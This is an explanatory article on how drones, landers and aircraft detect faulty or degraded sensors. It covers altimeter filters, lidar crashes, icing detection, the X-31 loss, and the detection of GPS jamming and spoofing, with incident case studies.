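ispace had added the filter to protect the lander from a failed altimeter. The original landing site was a plain with few craters, but the company moved it after the main design review in February 2021. ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately represented the terrain on the new route.

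A little algebra shows why the jump was ambiguous:

reading = true altitude + sensor error

prediction = true altitude + model error

residual = sensor error − model error

The residual is the measured altitude minus the predicted altitude, so the true altitude cancels out and only the errors remain. A residual of 3 kilometers can come from a rangefinder that reads 3 kilometers too high, or from a prediction that is 3 kilometers too low because it leaves out a crater. Changing the threshold cannot separate the two cases, because the residual is the same in both.

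Which explanation is more likely depends on where the lander is. Suppose the rangefinder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false jump like this during the descent. Over a plain where the chance of a 3-kilometer drop is 1 in a million, a sensor fault is a thousand times more likely than a real drop. On a route that certainly crosses such a drop, the real drop is a thousand times more likely than a fault. A rule that made sense for the first landing site could therefore be wrong for the second.

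ispace's next lander crashed in June 2025, this time because of the rangefinder itself. ispace (2025) traced that loss to an anomaly in the instrument. In Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, the company's analysis puts the fault in the hardware, which gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up. Simply trusting the rangefinder might have saved the first lander but would have done nothing for the second.

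The software on two Amazon delivery drones made the opposite error to Hakuto-R's and accepted a false altitude. On December 16, 2024, an MK30 drone was preparing to land at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to all six propellers 217 feet (66 meters) above the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal that draws on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, attributes the shutdowns to faulty readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height. The readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software shut down the motors.

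Sources disagree about the role of rain. Bloomberg reports that the NTSB said a software update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, and that the drones were flying in light rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. That statement of cause mentions neither rain nor a missing sensor. The false altitude and the software update are therefore much better established than the rain.

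The NTSB's stated cause does not settle whether two sensors that Amazon removed from the MK30 would have prevented the crashes. The previous model, the MK27, had two "squat switches", metal prongs that the ground pushes in at touchdown. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Three unnamed people said the switches might have prevented the crashes. Under the reported voting rule they should have, because two unpressed switches would have outvoted one false lidar reading. Amazon called the reporting misleading, and said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than the MK27.

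Both drones failed within minutes of each other, as one would expect if they shared software. A second lidar running the same update might have failed too, but a squat switch, which detects contact with the ground, would not have shared the lidar's error. Amazon later changed the drone's altitude sensing and says it now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause a crash.

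A filter like Hakuto-R's might have saved the drones, because a drone can't fall from 66 meters to zero in an instant, but the same kind of rule led to the lander's crash. To tell a broken sensor from a wrong assumption, a machine needs other evidence, such as a different kind of sensor, a terrain map or a check on what should happen next. A touchdown should have jolted Hakuto-R and ended its descent. Software that checked for either could have detected that the altitude estimate might be wrong while the lander still had fuel.

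### How much sensor error can a decision tolerate?

A sensor can also degrade without failing. Whether a machine can still act on the sensor's readings then depends on the decision it has to make. In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu tried to find the point at which a pilot would no longer consider the information good enough.

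In one simulation, an unarmed surveillance drone detects a hostile aircraft approaching from 60 nautical miles away. The drone must withdraw temporarily when the aircraft comes within 20 miles and abandon its mission at 10. Troops on the ground lose information if it leaves too early, but it risks being attacked if it stays too long. The drone combines readings from its radar and infrared sensor into one estimate of the aircraft's position.

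Each of the two sensors could be wrong about horizontal angle, vertical angle and range. Costello and Xu gave each of these six errors a standard deviation of 3, 5 or 7 (degrees for the angles, nautical miles for range) and ran all 729 combinations. They measured how far the estimated position was from the real aircraft, then fitted an equation that predicts this distance from the six errors. Four senior naval officers helped set the maximum acceptable distance, which was 800 meters at 20 miles and 400 meters at 10.

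To allow for error in the equation itself, Costello and Xu lowered the limits on predicted error to 727 meters for deciding whether to withdraw and 363 meters for deciding whether to abandon the mission. With all six sensor errors at 5, the equation predicts an error of about 582 meters at 20 miles, which is small enough for the first decision. At 10 miles the predicted error falls to 443 meters, but this is still too large for the second.

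In a test on 25 new combinations of errors, the equation accepted eight at 10 miles, all of which were within the 400-meter limit. It rejected the other 17, although seven of those were also within the limit. In fault-monitoring terms, it produced seven false alarms and no missed detections.

The limits are based on four people's judgment of one invented scenario, and the sensor model is crude. The simulation also reused the same sequence of random errors in every run, which may explain the odd result that a larger radar range error slightly reduced the predicted position error. Costello and Xu suggest repeating the work with fresh random errors and then with a real aircraft.

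Their paper also describes a real case, in which a Marine Corps helicopter flew resupply tests under autonomous control. At least twice, a safety pilot took over because the helicopter was flying too close to trees. The test team kept the same sensors but added a delay before the helicopter moved, which gave its computers longer to process the sensor data, and saw no further problems with path planning.

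## How does a machine notice ice and other weather that weakens it?

Weather can weaken a machine without breaking any of its parts, as ice does to aircraft. Many clouds contain *supercooled* droplets, which stay liquid below 0 °C and freeze when they hit something. In cold clouds with little water, they freeze on contact into *rime*, a rough white layer that follows the shape of the surface. Closer to 0 °C, or in wetter clouds, some of the water flows back along the surface before it freezes and forms *glaze*, a clear, dense ice that often builds up into horns that stick out into the airflow.

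Ice on a wing adds drag, reduces lift and makes the wing stall (lose lift abruptly) at a smaller angle to the oncoming air. UBIQ Aerospace, a Norwegian company that makes de-icing systems for drones, cites simulations of severe icing in which lift fell by 37 percent, drag rose by 107 percent and the wing stalled at an angle 4 degrees smaller. Ice on a propeller reduces thrust and usually makes the blades harder to turn.

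Ice can also block a *pitot tube*, the forward-facing probe that most aircraft use to measure airspeed. Moving air raises the pressure in the tube, and software converts the rise into a speed:

airspeed = √(2 × pressure rise ÷ air density)

If ice lets through only a quarter of the pressure rise, the calculated airspeed is half the true one.

Small drones are especially vulnerable to icing because they have little spare power to overcome the extra drag, and because they fly slowly and so spend longer in a given cloud. *An Explorative Study on Using Carbon Nanotube-Based Superhydrophobic Self-Heating Coatings* gives both reasons and reports icing on 25 percent of flights in certain military operations.

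### One minute in an icing tunnel

Müller, Villeneuve and Hann (2026), in *UAV Icing*, measured how quickly a propeller loses thrust. They ran a 53-centimeter propeller, suited to a 25-kilogram fixed-wing drone, at a constant 4,200 revolutions per minute in a refrigerated wind tunnel and sprayed it with droplets of different sizes. After one minute the changes were these:

| Typical droplet diameter | Thrust | Power drawn |
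|---|---|---|
| 20 micrometers | down 28% | down 10% |
| 40 micrometers | down 100% | up 40% |
| 60 micrometers | down 120% | up 60% |

A loss of more than 100 percent means the propeller had begun to hold the aircraft back. The losses were worst at −5 °C, the warmest temperature tested. In those runs, chunks of ice flew off after about half a minute and thrust recovered, then fell again. Sometimes one blade shed its ice before the other, which unbalances a propeller and makes it vibrate.

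These percentages would be smaller for a propeller producing more thrust. At 4,200 revolutions per minute, the clean propeller produced only about 15 newtons, so a modest loss was a large percentage. At 4,400, it produced 25 newtons and kept about a fifth of that after a minute of icing. *Identification of an Electric UAV Propulsion System in Icing Conditions* (2023) averaged its results over a range of motor speeds and three sizes of ice, and found 40 percent less thrust and 16 percent more torque.

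Power dropped with the smallest droplets, so a monitor that detected ice only by a rise in power at a fixed rotation speed would have missed this ice. Müller and colleagues attribute the drop to a sharp corner on the front edge of this make of propeller, which disturbs the airflow until a little ice smooths it over. The propeller was still producing about 20 percent less thrust per watt, so the monitor has to compare power with thrust.

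### Sensing ice directly or inferring it

An aircraft can carry sensors that detect supercooled droplets in the air or ice building up on a small surface, and it can also infer ice from its own performance. *Flight Test Results for Performance-Based Ice Detection* (Deiler, 2024) explains why none of these methods is enough alone. When an aircraft enters an icing cloud, only the droplet sensor responds, because no ice has formed yet. When the aircraft leaves, the droplet sensor reads clear while the wings are still iced. The ice sensor may then lose its ice before the wings do, and after that only the aircraft's performance shows that ice remains.

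Deiler's method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, compares the rate at which an aircraft gains or loses energy with the rate expected of a clean aircraft at the same thrust. Any shortfall becomes an estimate of extra drag:

extra drag = missing power ÷ airspeed

If a drone flying at 20 meters per second has 40 watts of unexplained power use, it has about 2 newtons of extra drag. In the flight tests, the software raised an alarm when extra drag stayed above 10 percent of the aircraft's basic drag for most of a 20-second window. It cleared the alarm only after drag had been back to normal for three minutes.

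Deiler replayed recorded data from one flight of a business jet near the Great Lakes in 2023. In all five icing encounters, the method detected ice within two minutes of it starting to build up. The extra drag reached about 25 percent, and the alarm stayed on until the ice melted in warmer air. The replay used a corrected engine model, so the results depend on knowing the engine's thrust accurately. A second aircraft, a turboprop, met large droplets over France while its de-icing system was working. Its estimated drag fell for a couple of minutes, even though a droplet sensor alone would have indicated worsening conditions.

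Drones rarely carry dedicated ice sensors, so they rely more on inferring ice from its effects on flight, but much of the evidence for this approach comes from simulation. *Particle Filtering-Based In-Flight Icing Detection for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Souanef, Tadjine and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fixed-wing drone and estimated changes in its lift and drag from airspeed and acceleration. With moderate icing that built up over 200 seconds, the faster method raised the alarm about 44 seconds after onset and the smoother one after about 83 seconds. A conventional Kalman filter did badly when the sensor noise did not follow a bell curve, typically reporting ice before there was any.

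Souanef and colleagues assume that nothing else is wrong with the drone. A damaged wing could also add drag, so they suggest checking the air temperature to help rule out false alarms. Their method also uses airspeed readings from a pitot tube, which the same ice may block.

Testing on real drones is risky. The thesis *Model-Based In-Flight Icing Detection for Fixed-Wing UAVs* aimed to measure how an iced drone flies, but the drone crashed during the flight experiments, and the detector ran only in simulation. A drone can sense ice directly without a separate instrument. The system in *Experimental Investigations of an Icing Protection System for UAVs* (2019) detects ice from temperature signals at the wing's heated front edge.

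### How an autopilot hides the ice

As long as an autopilot can hold speed and height, ice has no visible effect on either. Ercan and Dalkın (2025), in *Full-Vehicle Experimental Investigation of Propeller Icing on a Hovering Quadcopter*, flew an unmodified consumer drone in a cold chamber and sprayed it with supercooled water. The flight controller kept adjusting the four motors to hold the hover, and the effect of the ice appeared in the electrical data. Two affected motors drew about 26 and 16 percent more power in glaze ice than in rime ice, and the battery ended at 70 percent of its starting charge in glaze and 74 percent in rime. These figures compare two kinds of ice, not iced blades with clean ones, and the glaze runs delivered about three times as much water.

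Suppose a fixed-wing drone normally cruises at 400 watts and ice raises this to 520. A battery with 200 watt-hours left will last 23 minutes instead of 30, even though the drone flies at the same speed and height.

Ice also makes it harder for the drone to escape by climbing. Say the drone needs 400 watts to cruise without ice, its motor can deliver at most 600, and ice adds 20 watts to the cruise requirement every minute. The drone can hold its speed and height for ten minutes, but not both after that. If it weighs 4 kilograms and turns half the motor's power into useful work, climbing at 2 meters per second takes about 160 watts on top of cruise. A monitor set to raise an alarm at 10 percent extra power goes off after two minutes, when the drone can still climb at that rate. Four minutes later, it can climb at only half that rate. Müller and Hann (2024), in an earlier *UAV Icing* paper,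 warn that a drone may lose both height and stability once it needs more power than its motors can supply.

Ice can shrink a wing's stall margin in the same way. If ice cuts lift by 37 percent at every angle of attack, an autopilot that was holding the wing at 5 degrees has to raise it to about 8 to maintain level flight. If the ice also lowers the stall angle from 15 degrees to 11, the margin shrinks from 10 degrees to 3.

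As with the damaged propeller in the previous section, the drone can detect the problem from the autopilot's commands. The autopilot calls for more motor power and a higher wing angle than usual for the airspeed and weight long before the drone slows or sinks.

### The loss of the X-31

On January 19, 1995, ice over the California desert destroyed one of NASA's two X-31s, experimental jets that the United States and Germany had built to test extreme maneuvers. The X-31 had a pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, but its computers set how far the control surfaces moved in response to the stick. That distance depended on airspeed, because a control surface has less effect in slower air. At half the speed, it has to move about four times as far to have the same effect.

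About 20 months earlier, engineers had fitted a new airspeed probe that was more accurate when the jet flew nose-high. The new probe had no heater, because the team did not want to wait for a heated version and the desert air was usually dry. Nobody relabeled the heater switch in the cockpit, and four of the five active X-31 pilots believed it still worked. Mission rules prohibited flying in cloud or precipitation. According to *X-31's loss*, Levine's article for NASA staff, there was no separate rule against icing conditions, even though simulations had shown that an iced probe could cause a loss of control.

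Lang was flying just below high cloud when he switched on the heater and asked the control room to remind him to turn it off. An engineer there said on the internal line that the heater was not connected, but the test conductor, who handled communication with Lang, did not tell him right away. Lang then read out a speed of 207 knots with the nose 20 degrees above the airflow. At that angle the X-31 should have been flying at about 135 to 140 knots. A test device designed to lock out above 200 knots also failed to start. Lang and the control room went on to the landing checklist.

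As the jet descended, more ice blocked the probe and the indicated speed fell to somewhere between 48 and 100 knots, while the true speed was about 170. In response, the computers moved the controls far too much for the true speed. The test conductor finally told Lang that the heater might not be connected. Two seconds after Lang's reply, a warning tone sounded and the jet pitched up out of control. Lang ejected ten seconds later and survived with injuries. The ice melted as the empty jet fell, and its controls were working properly again before it hit the ground.

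David Webber, who was taking notes in the control room, described the delay in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2024). He sat between a systems engineer who knew that the heater was disconnected and a newer test conductor who needed convincing. Static on the line kept the lead engineer, John Bosworth, from clearly hearing what Lang said about the heater. The chase pilot could hear only the control room's half of the conversation.

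The jet's software could not detect the error either. Two computers processed the airspeed and the software checked that they agreed, but both took their pressure readings from the same iced probe. Extra probes might have iced up together, as the probes on Air France 447 did in 2009. Comparing airspeed with the angle of the nose would have exposed an error of about 70 knots. Investigators found that the team had wrongly believed the software could catch abrupt changes in the airspeed data.

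The X-31 also had a backup control mode that used fixed settings and did not need the airspeed. Bosworth said that this mode could have saved the aircraft. But the pilot had to select it, and neither the manual nor the training prepared him to do so without an alert. Some team members thought the official report should have said more about the decision to continue testing with such a large airspeed discrepancy. Their criticism is reasonable, although even if the control room had discussed the discrepancy for longer, someone would still have had to select the backup mode.

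Newer methods can estimate airspeed without a probe. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) calculates it from the propeller's power and rotation rate, which would give a second estimate to compare with the reading from a blocked pitot tube. However, ice on the propeller changes how power and rotation rate relate to airspeed, so icing could make both estimates wrong at the same time.

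### Rain, fog and snow on cameras and lidar

Weather can also impair a machine's sensors without affecting its motors or wings. A drop on a camera lens blurs part of the image, and fog reduces contrast, especially for distant objects. Lidar detects objects from the laser pulses they reflect, so raindrops and snowflakes produce false points close to the sensor, and fewer pulses return from objects farther away.

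Fog affects lidar more than cameras because a lidar pulse crosses it twice, out and back. Suppose visibility is 100 meters, meaning that a dark object at that distance keeps only 5 percent of its contrast. At 50 meters, the object keeps about 22 percent of its contrast for a camera, but a lidar pulse returns with about 5 percent of its clear-air strength.

Software can estimate how much weather has weakened its sensors by checking things whose appearance it can predict. It can measure how sharp lane markings look, count isolated lidar points that vanish in the next scan, and record how far ahead the road surface still reflects a pulse. An area with no reflections may be empty road, or it may hide a truck. If the software estimates that its lidar currently reaches only 40 meters, it can treat everything beyond that as unknown and slow the car until it can stop within that distance. Detecting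 rain does not show how deep the water on the road is, which a later section discusses.

### Heating, leaving or landing

An aircraft can heat its surfaces continuously to keep ice from forming (*anti-icing*) or in bursts to remove it (*de-icing*). De-icing generally takes less energy, but it lets some ice build up between bursts, and meltwater can refreeze behind the heated strip. Müller and Hann (2023), in another *UAV Icing* paper, calculated that the heat a propeller needs depends most on the outside temperature, then on the amount of water in the cloud. *A Survey of Medical Drones from Flight Dynamics, Guidance, Navigation, and Control* (2026) describes a heated rotor that stayed clear for 15 minutes in glaze at 0 °C but could not fully prevent rime at −10 °C. Müller and colleagues report that a heated version of their propeller can prevent ice down to −15 °C.

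If the 400-watt drone ran a 60-watt heater throughout the flight, 200 watt-hours would last 26 minutes, compared with 23 minutes with ice and 30 minutes with no ice and the heater off. Running the heater for only ten minutes in cloud would use 10 watt-hours, enough for a minute and a half of normal cruising. A reliable detector therefore saves energy as well as giving a warning.

Leaving the icing layer can also take little energy. Under the same assumptions as before, a 4-kilogram drone uses about 6.5 watt-hours to climb 300 meters, roughly as much as a minute of cruising. But the drone has to know whether the warmer air is above or below it. Deiler's business jet climbed out of the ice because the air above was warmer, while the turboprop over France descended. Vajda (2020) programmed an expert system in *An Ontological Approach to Autonomous Navigational Decision Making in Aircraft Systems*.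 It combines information about the weather, the aircraft's condition and its route. In a simulated flight, the system controlled the anti-icing equipment and took the aircraft below the icing layer.

Landing early ends the exposure and saves the most energy, but it needs a safe site within reach, and an iced wing has to land faster because it stalls at a higher speed. Many operators avoid the choice by postponing the flight until icing conditions have passed, which a survey by Løw-Hansen, Hann and colleagues (2023), also titled *UAV Icing*, described as the existing solution for small fixed-wing drones. Heated drones may make it possible to fly in those conditions instead. UBIQ Aerospace's *D•ICE Systems Demonstrated at Arctic Warrior 2025* describes a flight into known icing conditions in Norway, although this is a manufacturer's account of its own demonstration.

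## How can a machine tell that its GPS position is jammed or false?

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, so its effects can be detected in the motors and controls. A false satellite position does not slow the aircraft or drain its battery, and the receiver may report it with the same stated accuracy as a true position.

GPS is the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Europe runs Galileo, Russia runs GLONASS and China runs BeiDou. *Jamming* drowns out the satellites' signals, so the receiver reports a poor position or none at all. *Spoofing* imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position or time. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), published by the European aviation regulator EASA, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk. Pilots usually notice jamming at once because their systems lose the signal, but they may not notice spoofing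 for some time.

### From signal delays to a position

Each satellite broadcasts the time and a description of its orbit. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. But the receiver's inexpensive clock is always slightly wrong, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 meters. Engineers therefore call the result a *pseudorange*:

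pseudorange = true distance + (speed of light × clock error) + other errors

The clock error is the same for every satellite, so the receiver must solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the clock error. This takes four equations, one from each of four satellites. Solving for the clock error also gives the receiver very accurate time.

GPS signals travel more than 20,000 kilometers and arrive extremely weak. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of defenses for drones, puts the received power as low as −160 decibel-watts, or one ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. That is well below the receiver's own electrical noise. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* compares the signal to the light of a 50-watt bulb 22,000 kilometers away. A receiver can find the signal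 only because it knows the code that each satellite repeats.

A jammer needs little power to drown out GPS signals. According to Zeng and colleagues, a one-watt jammer can disrupt reception within 30 kilometers. An attacker can also spoof, or forge, civil signals because their format is public, so a receiver cannot reject a forgery by its format alone.

Jamming is easier to notice than a false signal, but it can still be deadly. In May 2012, operators in South Korea lost control of a 150-kilogram reconnaissance drone, which crashed into its ground station, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. Scientific American reports that North Korean jamming most likely set off the events that led to the crash, and that mistakes by the operators contributed.

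### Signal strength and receiver gain

A receiver automatically adjusts its *gain*, or amplification, to keep the amplified power steady. A jammer adds to the incoming power, so the gain drops. If the jammer adds as much power as the noise already present, the incoming power doubles and the ratio of signal to noise halves. Software can detect the drops in gain and in this ratio with almost no extra computing.

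Gain and signal-to-noise ratio together also help to distinguish jamming from spoofing. According to Zeng and colleagues, a drop in both points to jamming, while a change in gain without a matching change in the ratio suggests spoofing, because the receiver is tracking a strong false signal.

This check can miss a false signal only slightly stronger than the real one, because it barely changes the total power. Ordinary changes in reception can also cause false alarms. Zeng and colleagues cite a method that detected 98 percent of spoofing signals about three times as strong as the real ones, but with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. An older method had a false-alarm rate of 30 percent.

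Software can also examine how well the incoming signal matches the satellite's code at slightly different delays. A single clean signal produces a symmetrical peak. A second, false signal distorts that peak, but so does a reflection from a building. On a standard set of spoofing recordings from Texas, one method detected 87 percent of cases with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Another method, which tried to separate reflections from spoofing, detected 95 percent in one scenario at the same false-alarm rate.

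### Do the satellites agree with one another?

A receiver usually picks up more than the four satellites it needs, and it can use the extra ones as a check. This is the basis of *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, or RAIM, which aviation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. The receiver calculates a position from all the satellites and works out what each pseudorange should be at that position. It then adds up the differences:

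score = sum of (residual ÷ expected error)²

Eight satellites and four unknowns leave four independent checks. If only ordinary random errors are present, the score averages 4 and exceeds 18.5 0.1 percent of the time. Suppose the expected error is 3 meters and one pseudorange is wrong by 30. The calculated position shifts to absorb some of the error, but for a typical satellite about half of the squared error remains in the residuals. The score then averages about 54, far above the threshold of 18.5. An error of 10 meters raises the average to only about 10, so it usually goes undetected.

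With only four satellites, some position and clock error always fit the measurements exactly, so the residuals are zero and the test can't detect a fault. Detecting one takes at least five satellites, and identifying the faulty satellite takes at least six.

RAIM works well when one satellite is wrong and the others are right. It cannot detect a complete set of forged signals that agree on a false position, because the residuals are then as small as they would be for a true one. Comparing the altimeters with a shared software bug, described earlier, has the same weakness. Comparing GPS with Galileo helps if only one is spoofed, but Zeng and colleagues warn that spoofers can imitate several systems at once.

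The machine can also easily check its GPS receiver's clock error, which normally changes smoothly. A sudden jump may mean that the receiver has switched to false signals. A jump of one microsecond would appear as 300 meters in the receiver's calculation, even if the position looked reasonable. This check misses forged signals whose timing closely matches that of the real ones.

### Comparing the position with motion sensors

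An inertial navigation system uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get the change in position. The sensors need no radio signals, so jamming and spoofing do not affect their readings.

Suppose the satellite position has a standard deviation of 3 meters along one direction and the inertial position has one of 4 meters. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 meters. The test is:

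score = (disagreement ÷ 5 meters)²

With a threshold of 10.8, which corresponds to a disagreement of about 16 meters, about 0.1 percent of checks give a false alarm. A disagreement of 20 meters scores 16 and raises the alarm, while 10 meters scores 4 and passes. Random errors can bring the two estimates closer together, so a satellite position that is truly 20 meters off will fail only about three in four checks.

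The test gets weaker the longer the inertial system runs without correction. A constant error in measured acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

If the acceleration error has a standard deviation of 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the test weakens as follows:

| Time since the last trusted satellite position | Standard deviation of inertial position | Smallest disagreement that raises an alarm |
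|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 4 m | 16 m |
| 30 seconds | 6 m | 22 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 61 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 1,480 m |

Gyroscope errors make matters worse. If they throw off the software's estimate of which way is down by a tenth of a degree, the software will mistake part of gravity for a sideways acceleration of 0.017 meters per second squared.

Navigation software normally uses satellite positions to correct drift in the inertial estimate. But if a false satellite position moves away slowly from the true one, the software may mistake the difference for inertial drift and adjust a good estimate toward the false position, so that the two agree but are both wrong. Zeng and colleagues cite vehicle experiments in which covert spoofing shifted the position by 157 meters within 100 seconds.

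The machine could avoid this contamination by keeping a second inertial estimate that it never corrects with satellite data, but that estimate drifts, as the table shows. A false position that moves away from the true one at half a meter per second would be off by 15 meters after 30 seconds and 30 meters after a minute, both below the alarm level.

Sudden changes are easier to detect. If the satellite data show a turn that the gyroscopes did not measure, something is wrong. One system that Zeng and colleagues describe compared sensor data this way and detected spoofing within a second of its start. Another compared satellite positions with motion estimated from a camera and inertial sensors. It detected 98.75 percent of attacks, in less than a second on average, but it needs good light and a suitable altitude.

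### Where the signals come from

Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its false signals from one place. A receiver with two or more antennas can detect the difference, because a signal usually reaches one antenna slightly before another.

A machine with two antennas can check whether its GPS signals arrive from different directions. GPS's main civil signal has a wavelength of about 19 centimeters. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, a signal arriving at right angles to the line between them reaches both at once. A signal arriving at 60 degrees to that line travels a quarter of a wavelength, or 4.8 centimeters, farther to one antenna than to the other. This difference should vary among signals from eight satellites. If it is the same for all eight, the signals probably come from a single transmitter.

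This test can detect a forged set of signals that passes RAIM and has a realistic strength. It is less reliable against several transmitters in different places, and reflections can disrupt it. Extra antennas add cost and weight, and a conventional array needs more antennas than the number of signals it handles. Some newer designs are simpler, such as one Zeng and colleagues describe with three inexpensive antennas in a line, which reduced the spread of errors in estimated direction by 55 percent.

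An antenna array can also help a receiver keep working by combining the signals from its antennas so that those from the direction of the interference cancel out. The US military's Gray Eagle drone carries an array for this purpose.

Some less expensive designs assume that interference comes from the ground. One adds a downward-facing antenna and compares the signal power it receives with that received by the main antenna. Another puts metal shielding around the antenna to block signals from low angles. Neither design would offer much protection against a transmitter high in the sky, such as a satellite. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) describes research that traced powerful interference across Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system.

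### Signed messages

A digital signature lets a receiver check who produced a message. Galileo provides a version of this called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from its navigation message, broadcasts the tag, and reveals the key later. The receiver checks that the key is genuine, then repeats the calculation. If someone has changed the satellite's orbit or clock data, the two tags will not match.

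The receiver also needs a rough idea of the time from another source, so it can check that a message arrived before its key was released. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to produce a matching tag.

OSNMA protects the content of the message, but a receiver calculates its position from when the signal arrives. If someone records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it, the signature remains valid, but each extra microsecond of delay adds 300 meters to the pseudorange. The checks on clock error, motion and direction are still useful for this reason. OSNMA does not stop jamming or authenticate unsigned signals from other systems.

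### The 2012 drone demonstration

On June 19, 2012, University of Texas researchers showed that other sensors do not necessarily protect a drone from spoofing. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, which the US Department of Homeland Security invited the researchers to run at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They used an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone similar to those used by police, about 5 feet long and weighing about 10 pounds.

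The drone was hovering about 60 feet up when its receiver began to follow the team's false signals. These indicated that it was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot took over before it hit the ground.

The Hornet Mini had an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, and its software combined them with GPS in a Kalman filter. The software took height from the altimeter rather than GPS, but the filter still used GPS vertical speed to predict the drone's height, and this was enough to bring the drone down. A false reading can pull a combined estimate away from the truth unless the software tests the reading first. The Hornet Mini's software could have compared the climb reported by GPS with the altimeter reading.

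Accounts of the distance differ. Shepard and colleagues give 620 meters, Scientific American about half a kilometer, and the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) about a kilometer. The 620-meter figure is probably the most accurate because it comes from the team's technical account.

In the demonstration, the team briefly controlled a hovering drone whose position it knew, which is less than a full hijacking. Shepard and colleagues say that making a drone crash would not be difficult, but controlling it precisely would be, because the spoofer has to know the drone's true position and anticipate what its autopilot will do.

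A month later, Humphreys testified to Congress. His testimony (Humphreys, 2012, *Taking It to the House*) calls for signed civil signals and for spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational drones heavier than 18 pounds. That weight limit would have exempted the 10-pound Hornet Mini. Shepard and colleagues proposed counting a navigation system as spoof-resistant if it could withstand or detect four standard attacks in a laboratory. They also wanted drones to have a way to fly without GPS, since a drone that could only detect an attack would have no position to use.

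### How common is interference?

Interference with aviation has increased sharply since 2021, although the available counts measure different things. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, uses data recorded by aircraft. It gives these rates of GPS signal loss:

| Year | Losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
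| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

One flight can lose its signal more than once, so these figures do not mean that 5.7 percent of flights lost GPS in 2025. The figures may also miss spoofing, because they count losses of signal and a spoofed receiver may appear to have a good one. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives a much lower figure. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites an ICAO regional safety report that lists 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Of these, 25,756 were reports of jamming and 10,497 were reports of spoofing.

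The best-known figures on spoofing come from OPSGROUP, an organization for people who work in international flight operations. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) estimates that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day by the late summer of 2024, up from 300 a day in the first half of the year. OPSGROUP calls this a 500 percent increase, but it is a 400 percent increase. EconoTimes wrongly attributes the report to ICAO.

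The ICAO report counted as many spoofing events in 21 months as there would be spoofed flights in one week at OPSGROUP's rate. The two figures cover different regions and periods, but a gap this large suggests that most encounters go unreported.

Most of this spoofing is a side effect of conflict. OPSGROUP found that governments were responsible, with few exceptions, and found no direct attacks on civilian aircraft. Interference can also happen without a conflict. In 2022, an unauthorized transmitter disrupted flights near Denver, according to NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association.

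ESA reports that malicious interference also affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first quarter. That count comes from GPSPatron, a company that monitors interference. These totals cover crewed aircraft and ships, so they don't measure how often drones encounter interference.

### Navigating without satellites

After rejecting its satellite position, a machine needs another way to navigate. Suppose the delivery drone from earlier sections loses GPS 400 seconds' flight from base. With the acceleration error used above, inertial navigation alone would leave it about 800 meters off. If it used airspeed and a compass, with a wind estimate wrong by 1 meter per second, it would be about 400 meters off. A camera that tracked its movement over the ground with an error of 1 percent would bring it within 40 meters.

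The error in a camera's position estimate depends mostly on how far the drone has flown, while inertial error depends on how long it has been flying. If the drone hovers for five minutes, the camera's estimate will therefore drift much less. A camera can also remove accumulated error by recognizing a landmark on a stored map, but it may fail in darkness, in cloud or over featureless terrain.

Many drones have none of these options. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that most small commercial drones either depend entirely on GPS or lack sensors good enough for a long flight without it. Operators often program a drone to return to base if it loses its radio link, but this standard safety feature works only if the drone can determine its position, which may require GPS.

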